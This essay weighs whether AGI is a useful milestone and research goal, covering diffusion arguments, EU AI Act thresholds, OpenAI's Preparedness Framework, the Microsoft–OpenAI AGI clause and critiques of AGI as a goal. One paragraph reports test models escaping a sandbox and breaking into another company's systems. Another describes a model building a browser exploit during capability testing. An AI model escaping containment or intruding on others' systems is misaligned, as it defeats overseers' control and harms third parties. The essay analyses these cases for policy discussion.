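Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study AI at Princeton, think that even a clear definition of AGI wouldn't identify an important event. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb affected the war almost immediately. They expect that AGI's arrival won't be obvious and won't have such immediate effects.

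Their main reason is diffusion, the slow process by which people put an invention to use. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganize their work, and governments have to change laws. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate a system's capability (how well it solves the tasks people set it) from its power (its ability to change its surroundings). They argue that capability belongs to the system, but power depends on what people allow it to do. For example, a system can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't do. They therefore call it a category error to test a system in a laboratory to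 find out whether it outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because the answer also depends on the state of the world.

If people define AGI by its effects, nobody will know that it has arrived until diffusion is well advanced. A definition based on test performance would let them know sooner, but test results may be a poor guide to the effects. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

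Their argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but some effects don't have to wait for diffusion. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI can still be attacked with someone else's in the meantime, and an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up AI research without limit, that this could cause some sudden effects, and that people should have early warning of it. They add that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide the warning, because a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself, or could improve itself without being AGI. That seems right, but it means that some capability thresholds matter, even if AGI isn't one of them.

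Capability and power are also harder to separate than they look. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The models gained this power through their skill at breaking into computers, without anyone deciding to give it to them. However, OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, people could have limited the models' power, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but had not done so.

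### Rules that need a trigger

Brockman's announcement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived was a good test of the claim that declaring AGI changes nothing. Neither the US government's review of Astra nor the European Commission's powers to evaluate it depended on whether it was AGI. According to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026), the US review was voluntary, and the Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market.

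The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models but doesn't mention human-level ability. It defines them as models that show significant generality, are "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. This definition relies on comparative generality. A chatbot meets it and a chess engine doesn't, and applying it doesn't require testing people. The words "wide" and "competently" still leave borderline cases.

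Stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to society, apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". These capabilities at least match those of the most advanced models, so the comparison is with other machines. Under the Act as passed, regulators presume that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would take about 28 hours. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra.

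A developer can estimate this number before training starts, which makes it a far more practical trigger than an effect on society. But it is only loosely related to what a model can do. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power, and that model might fall below the threshold. Because the threshold can misclassify models, the Act lets a developer argue that a model above it doesn't pose the risks in question, and lets the Commission apply the stricter duties to a model below it.

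AI companies' own safety frameworks instead name particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The last is close to the early warning that Narayanan and Kapoor want. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the "Critical" threshold by developing "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected, important systems without human help. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about.

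OpenAI acted on this threshold before Astra had any customers. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached it, and was pausing any internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company, which had already delayed parts of the model's development and release, then classed it as Critical and planned to limit access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

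Whatever the merits of OpenAI's safeguards, the threshold connected a test result to a particular precaution while the result was still uncertain, which no definition of AGI has done. The threshold isn't perfectly precise, because OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many", and OpenAI also wrote the threshold and sells the model.

A list of dangers can also miss some. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. A gradual loss of jobs over 20 years might be severe but neither immediate nor impossible to undo. Someone worried about such a loss would learn more from Karnofsky's test of jobs and wages.

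### When AGI was in a contract

For several years, the most important legal trigger based on AGI was in a private contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". Under the contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses therefore had at least one very large exception when they wrote it.

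The charter's definition was too loose for a contract worth billions. The $100 billion profit criterion came from a 2023 agreement that the companies had not published. The Information reported in December 2024 that the figure was roughly the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, and that OpenAI's systems only had to be able to generate it. This is a strange way to describe intelligence, because the systems could stop being AGI without changing. If a rival released an equally good model and prices collapsed, they might no longer be able to earn that much. The criterion is easier to understand as a financial condition, since it protected the investors' returns before their rights ran out. But even people who agreed about last year's profits could disagree about whether the systems were able to generate $100 billion.

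According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. They also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. A verified declaration would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, unless that had already expired in 2030. The announcement didn't specify who would sit on the panel or what definition of AGI they would use.

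The panel's role lasted six months. The terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April don't mention AGI. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to a report that Siegler quotes, Brockman confirmed this at the Astra launch, saying that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

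Two companies with excellent lawyers and a lot of money at stake tried using a profit figure and a panel of experts to decide whether AGI had been reached, but eventually chose dates instead. This suggests that borderline cases were a serious practical problem by 2026. If the original clause had still been in force in September, the remark "I think we're there" could have led to a lawsuit. The change doesn't show that AGI is incoherent, because contracts often leave out meaningful words that are expensive to argue about.

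### The same system with different effects

Seismologists measure an earthquake's magnitude, which is its size, separately from its intensity, which is how severely it shakes a particular place. In 2010, earthquakes of about magnitude 7 struck both Haiti and New Zealand. The Haiti earthquake probably killed more than 100,000 people, while the New Zealand earthquake killed almost nobody, partly because buildings there were stronger and partly because it was farther from a large city. Anyone who compared the earthquakes' sizes by their death tolls would be badly wrong.

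The effects of AI depend on its surroundings in the same way. The same model could transform medicine in a country that lets it prescribe drugs and have little effect in a country that doesn't. Different systems could also have the same effect. A mediocre chatbot that a billion people use and a brilliant one that only a few laboratories can afford might add equally to economic growth, but they would have different weaknesses and need different safeguards.

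A finance minister may reasonably care only about AI's effect on economic growth. But an engineer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know, before the model has had any effects, what it can do. OpenAI tested Astra by giving it a browser to attack, and learned that it could take over a computer through the browser.

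## Whether AGI should be the goal of AI research

OpenAI could test Astra for dangers without deciding whether it was AGI, but the company's mission is still to build AGI. Whether researchers should share that goal is a separate question from whether the idea is coherent, because how clearly a goal is defined doesn't determine whether it is worth pursuing. Doctors have pursued health for centuries with good results, though it has no exact definition. A target of seeing 95% of hospital patients within four hours is clear, but it gives staff no reason to hurry for someone who has already waited five.

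### Six traps

The most detailed case against the goal is *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. By a north-star goal they mean a single distant aim that guides a whole field. They describe six traps that lead researchers to choose goals badly, and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse:

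- The illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
- Supercharging bad science: when nobody has specified what a study is looking for, almost any result can look like progress.
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. The team puts Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence here.
- The goal lottery: a goal becomes popular through money, fashion or luck instead of merit.
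- Generality debt: researchers rely on a tool being "general" to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later.
- Normalized exclusion: users, experts from other fields and researchers without huge computing budgets get little say.

Critics who accuse AGI research of bad science say, in part, that it confuses exploring with testing. Suppose someone tries a model on 100 tasks, finds that it does surprisingly well on three, and presents those three as evidence of progress towards AGI. The results may be real, but they don't test the claim, because no result would have counted against it. A vague goal makes this mistake easier to make and harder to spot.

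For *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Hendrix (2025) interviewed three members of the team. Blili-Hamelin said that every problem they describe also exists independently of AGI. The team gives examples of AGI talk making these problems worse, but doesn't compare research that aims at AGI with research that doesn't, so the size of the effect is unknown. Another member, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, predicted in the same interview that people would declare AGI achieved because so much money had gone into it. Brockman and Huang declared it achieved 18 months later. This fits the team's account of incentives, but they might also have done so if the systems had clearly deserved the name.

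The team recommends that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes, and include more people in choosing those goals, such as users and the workers who label training data. Mitchell used to work on assistive technology, which aims to help a particular person with a particular task. For example, blind users can help set the goal for an app that reads medicine labels aloud, and anyone can check whether it meets that goal. The team would also spread computing power more evenly across such projects.

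Someone could accept most of this and still keep AGI as one goal among many. The team admits that it can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps, but doubts that a better definition would be enough, because "intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial however carefully researchers define them. That seems plausible, since many shoppers assume that "organic" means "healthy" even though governments define the term in great detail.

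If the field must have one overarching goal, the team proposes "the support and benefit of human beings". Few people would object to that, but it is even vaguer than AGI. OpenAI already promises in its charter that AGI "benefits all of humanity", so people who disagree completely about what to build could adopt the team's goal. The case for many specific goals is much stronger than the case for this single replacement.

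### The values inside a definition

Three members of the team had earlier sorted definitions of AGI by the choices they involve. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a dog intelligent describes what it does and also praises it. A definition of AGI therefore depends partly on which abilities people value.

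Their taxonomy has eight dimensions. Several of the contrasting answers come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares machines with both individual people and humanity's combined abilities.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does AGI need physical skills? | Yes: the Coffee Test | No: Morris and colleagues |
| Must people be able to measure it? | Yes: Morris and colleagues | No: Bostrom |
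| Does it matter how the system works? | Yes: Searle | No, only results: Morris and colleagues |
| Should intelligence be judged alone or in a group? | Alone: Chollet | In a group: Bostrom |
| Does intelligence include choosing worthwhile goals? | No: Legg and Hutter | It could: Blili-Hamelin and colleagues |
| Which tasks matter most? | Language: Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Logic and mathematics: Marcus |
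| Does matching humans require generality? | Yes: Goertzel | No: Bostrom |
| Should the definition borrow *g* from psychology? | Yes: Hernández-Orallo | No: most others |

Economic definitions of AGI clearly reflect values. On the usual reading of OpenAI's charter, looking after an old man is economically valuable work when a paid carer does it, but not when his daughter does it unpaid. Definitions that leave out the choice of goals also reflect values, though this is less obvious. If intelligence is only the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, a machine that carries out a terrible order efficiently is more intelligent than one that fails to. A company building to that definition has no reason to give its machines the ability to object.

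Some choices in the table are not mainly about values. A tester may leave out physical tasks because robots are expensive. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that it is an empirical question whether a machine must work like a brain to do what brains do. But even a choice made for convenience can affect what people build. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that research definitions set out what to measure and which failures matter. Critics of the levels of driving automation, which inspired Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI, say that those levels promoted a single vision of future transport. City planners who measure progress by how well cars drive themselves may not consider whether the city needs more buses.

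Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept definitions that contain values, but object to technical experts choosing those values alone. They suggest methods such as citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public debate an issue. An assembly seems a sensible way to decide which machines are worth building, but it would be less useful for deciding whether a test measures memory.

### AGI as an excuse

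The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make a more directly political criticism in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), calling claims of AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They mean that people use the promise of AGI to avoid their present obligations. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said not to worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. The investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to "crash wages" but make goods almost free. Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of AGI's computing power, as if that would meet all their needs. Hanna and Bender advise asking anyone who promotes AGI which social problem they are trying to paper over.

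AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Earlier promoters of technical fixes had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, but promoters of AGI can leave that for the machine to work out.

Some of this criticism relied on AI being weak, and that part is now outdated. Hanna and Bender described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words, and AI Now wrote of the "shallowness" of early 2025 models. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But the political criticism doesn't depend on what AI can do. A machine that designs a better wind turbine doesn't decide where the turbines go or who pays for them. And a government that puts off cutting emissions because it expects AGI risks other people's homes, even if AGI does arrive.

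The examples show that some powerful people use AGI as an excuse, but not that everyone who works towards AGI must. A researcher can want to build it and also vote for a carbon tax. Eryk Salvaggio, who was also in Hendrix's interview, allows for this when he advises policymakers to treat AGI as a political proposal and ask whether they would accept the same proposal if it came with any other technology.

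### Gebru and Torres on where the goal came from

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), which summarizes their 2024 paper, twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. Transhumanism then influenced six other movements, including effective altruism, which tries to do the most good using evidence, and longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. TESCREAL is an acronym for all seven. Gebru and Torres argue that wealthy followers of these movements paid for much of the push towards AGI, and that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics came with it. *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded,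 says the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power.

Gebru's most direct evidence concerns Goertzel. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she says that he wants AGI to create "post-humans". This is relevant to Goertzel's motives, but it is weak evidence about the motives of the thousands of people who now work on AGI. Gebru and Torres accept that many of them don't hold these beliefs, but still think the beliefs drive the race to build AGI.

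Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label can reveal assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, but objects that Torres treats the movements as one ideology. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he thinks AGI would kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

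Even an accurate history of the idea couldn't settle whether AGI is a good goal. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination. The charge that current AI systems harm marginalized groups is serious, but it needs evidence about those systems, and it would matter just as much if the idea of AGI had no connection to eugenics.

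### Testing a system with no stated scope

Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, says that undefined systems like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can test a lift because they know it will carry a certain weight up and down a shaft. If a company advertises a machine for every task, nobody can list all the conditions to test it under. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-scoped" systems instead.

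At least one researcher who works on AGI safety partly agrees. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI* argues that, in one sense, the methods engineers use for systems that must not fail obviously wouldn't work for AGI. It gives the example of an AGI told to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could write down in advance everything the AGI might need to do.

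Testers can narrow the problem by limiting what they test for. A hospital can check how well a general-purpose model summarizes referral letters and use it only for that, and OpenAI tested Astra for particular dangers. But neither approach shows that a model is safe for other uses, and showing that quickly gets harder as a model gains abilities. Ten abilities form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, and two abilities can be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone.

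People are general too, and employers hire them without testing every combination of their abilities. But employers also rely on references, supervision and the law, and a bad employee can do less damage than a flawed AI system used in many workplaces at once. Gebru and Torres therefore have a strong argument against releasing very general systems based on ordinary product tests. Their argument applies less clearly to studying such systems, since some of that study could lead to better tests.

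### The Turing trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) objects to one version of the goal, making machines like humans. He argues that workers become more valuable when machines let them do something new, but lose bargaining power when machines copy what they do and can replace them. If machines replace most workers, he thinks wealth and then political power will pass to the machines' owners. He calls this a trap because everyone else will have no means of getting either back.

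Brynjolfsson thinks three groups are drawn towards human-like AI. Researchers like to copy human abilities because humans prove that the task is possible. Managers find it easier to automate one worker's task than to redesign a business. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

To show what imitation would miss, he imagines that someone had automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free clay pots, but machines would have treated the sick by bleeding them. Most of the economic value created since then has come from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

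His historical evidence is mixed. Median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and 60% of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. He cites these figures to show that extending what people can do creates more value than replacing them. But the figures also suggest that economies can avoid the trap, since this growth happened even though employers have always wanted to save on labour. However, real wages for Americans with only a high-school education fell over the 40 years before he wrote, and he considers technology the biggest single cause. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether current AI is mainly extending what people can do or replacing them.

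How closely a machine resembles a human is also only loosely related to whether it replaces human workers. The power loom looked nothing like a weaver but replaced many weavers, while a chatbot that talks like a colleague may help a doctor do more. Brynjolfsson himself says that AGI, taken literally, would solve any problem that a human, animal or existing machine can solve, and so would not be human-like. His warning applies better to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, since such a system could presumably replace most workers.

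Brynjolfsson's remedies are fairer taxes and more training for workers. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) adds subsidies for AI that helps workers, such as tools for teachers. None of these requires researchers to give up AGI, and Brynjolfsson later helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of it.

### The case for the goal

The simplest reason to want AGI is that it could help with almost everything else. Hassabis has suggested that AI could help end all disease within about ten years, a forecast that Hanna and Bender cite as an example of hype. The date may well be wrong, but someone who wanted to cure a thousand diseases might sensibly build one machine that can do biology rather than a separate one for each disease.

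A shared goal can also direct effort towards general methods. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use increasing amounts of computing power tend to beat methods that build in human ways of thinking. Later results have mostly supported him. For example, a general-purpose model beat the specialized contest entries on the ARC-AGI tests. The goal of AGI has also attracted money on a scale that narrower goals rarely match. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes investment in OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion, made explicitly to fund AGI research.

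But successful general methods can come from research that isn't aimed at AGI. Google researchers working on translation introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Companies that wanted AGI then paid to make transformers much larger. The goal of AGI probably contributed more to the scale of the effort than to the original idea, which suggests that a field also needs people with narrower goals.

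A grand goal also doesn't guarantee good results. AI Now points to the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US government programme of the 1980s that spent a billion dollars on broad advances in AI and failed by its own standards. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) accepts AGI as a goal but argues that pursuing it directly is premature, because researchers haven't yet developed the abilities AGI would depend on. Subasioglu and Subasioglu add that groups pursue incompatible visions under the name of AGI. That weakens the claim that the goal coordinates them, though groups with different final aims can still share some intermediate goals.

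Another defence is that safety planning needs a word for systems that can do most of what people do. Keep the Future Human, a set of policy proposals, would treat building or running a highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Even a careful developer would have to pay for any harm the system did, much as the owner of a tiger would. A rule like this needs a way to identify broad systems, because a list of separate dangers could miss what a system can do by combining its abilities.

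*What Russell's Paradox can tell us about human level* replies that "AGI" is too badly defined to help, and that people should instead make precise claims, such as that an AI can do 80% of the tasks in software engineering jobs. Such claims are easier to check, but anyone who made enough of them to cover most kinds of human work would end up with something very close to a definition of AGI.

Safety planners therefore seem to need the concept, or one like it. That doesn't make AGI a good goal, since people can plan for things they don't want, as cities do for earthquakes. Planners can also use a term that doesn't refer to the human level, as the EU does in its rules for "general-purpose" models.

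Defenders of AGI as a goal can also say that the proposed replacements are no clearer. This is a fair criticism of "transformative AI" and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which are both vague. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good goal should lead to clear subgoals and come with a clear way of measuring progress, but their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, doesn't yet meet that standard. The criticism doesn't apply to someone who wants many specific goals instead of one grand one, because a goal like "read medicine labels aloud without mistakes" is much clearer than "AGI".

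### What a precise definition would change

Suppose everyone agreed to define AGI as scoring above the median of a representative sample of adults on each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, and agreed on which tests to use. The illusion of consensus would largely disappear among people who had read the definition. Companies could no longer announce AGI without evidence, and researchers would know in advance which results counted against a claim. The objection that AGI is too vague to guide research would no longer apply.

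Most of the other objections would remain. The definition would still contain values, although people could see them and argue about them. Precision doesn't prevent a goal lottery either. The $100 billion profit criterion was one of the most exact definitions of AGI anyone has used, but hardly anyone would defend it as a scientific goal. Researchers without large computing budgets would still have little influence. Politicians could still use AGI as an excuse for neglecting other problems, perhaps more convincingly if it had an official test. The Turing trap might even get worse, because companies would have an exact human standard to match.

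Gebru and Torres's argument about testing would also hold if AGI were defined, although it is about undefined systems. A definition can specify what a system must be able to do, but not everything people will use it for, and safety depends on both.

A precise definition also wouldn't show that general intelligence is worth building. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that research programmes should have to explain why it is valuable instead of assuming it is, and that companies racing for fear of being left behind may be pursuing something of uncertain value. Defenders can point to cures and mathematical proofs, which are real benefits, but they would still need to show that these benefits require a system as broad as AGI and outweigh the risks of building one.
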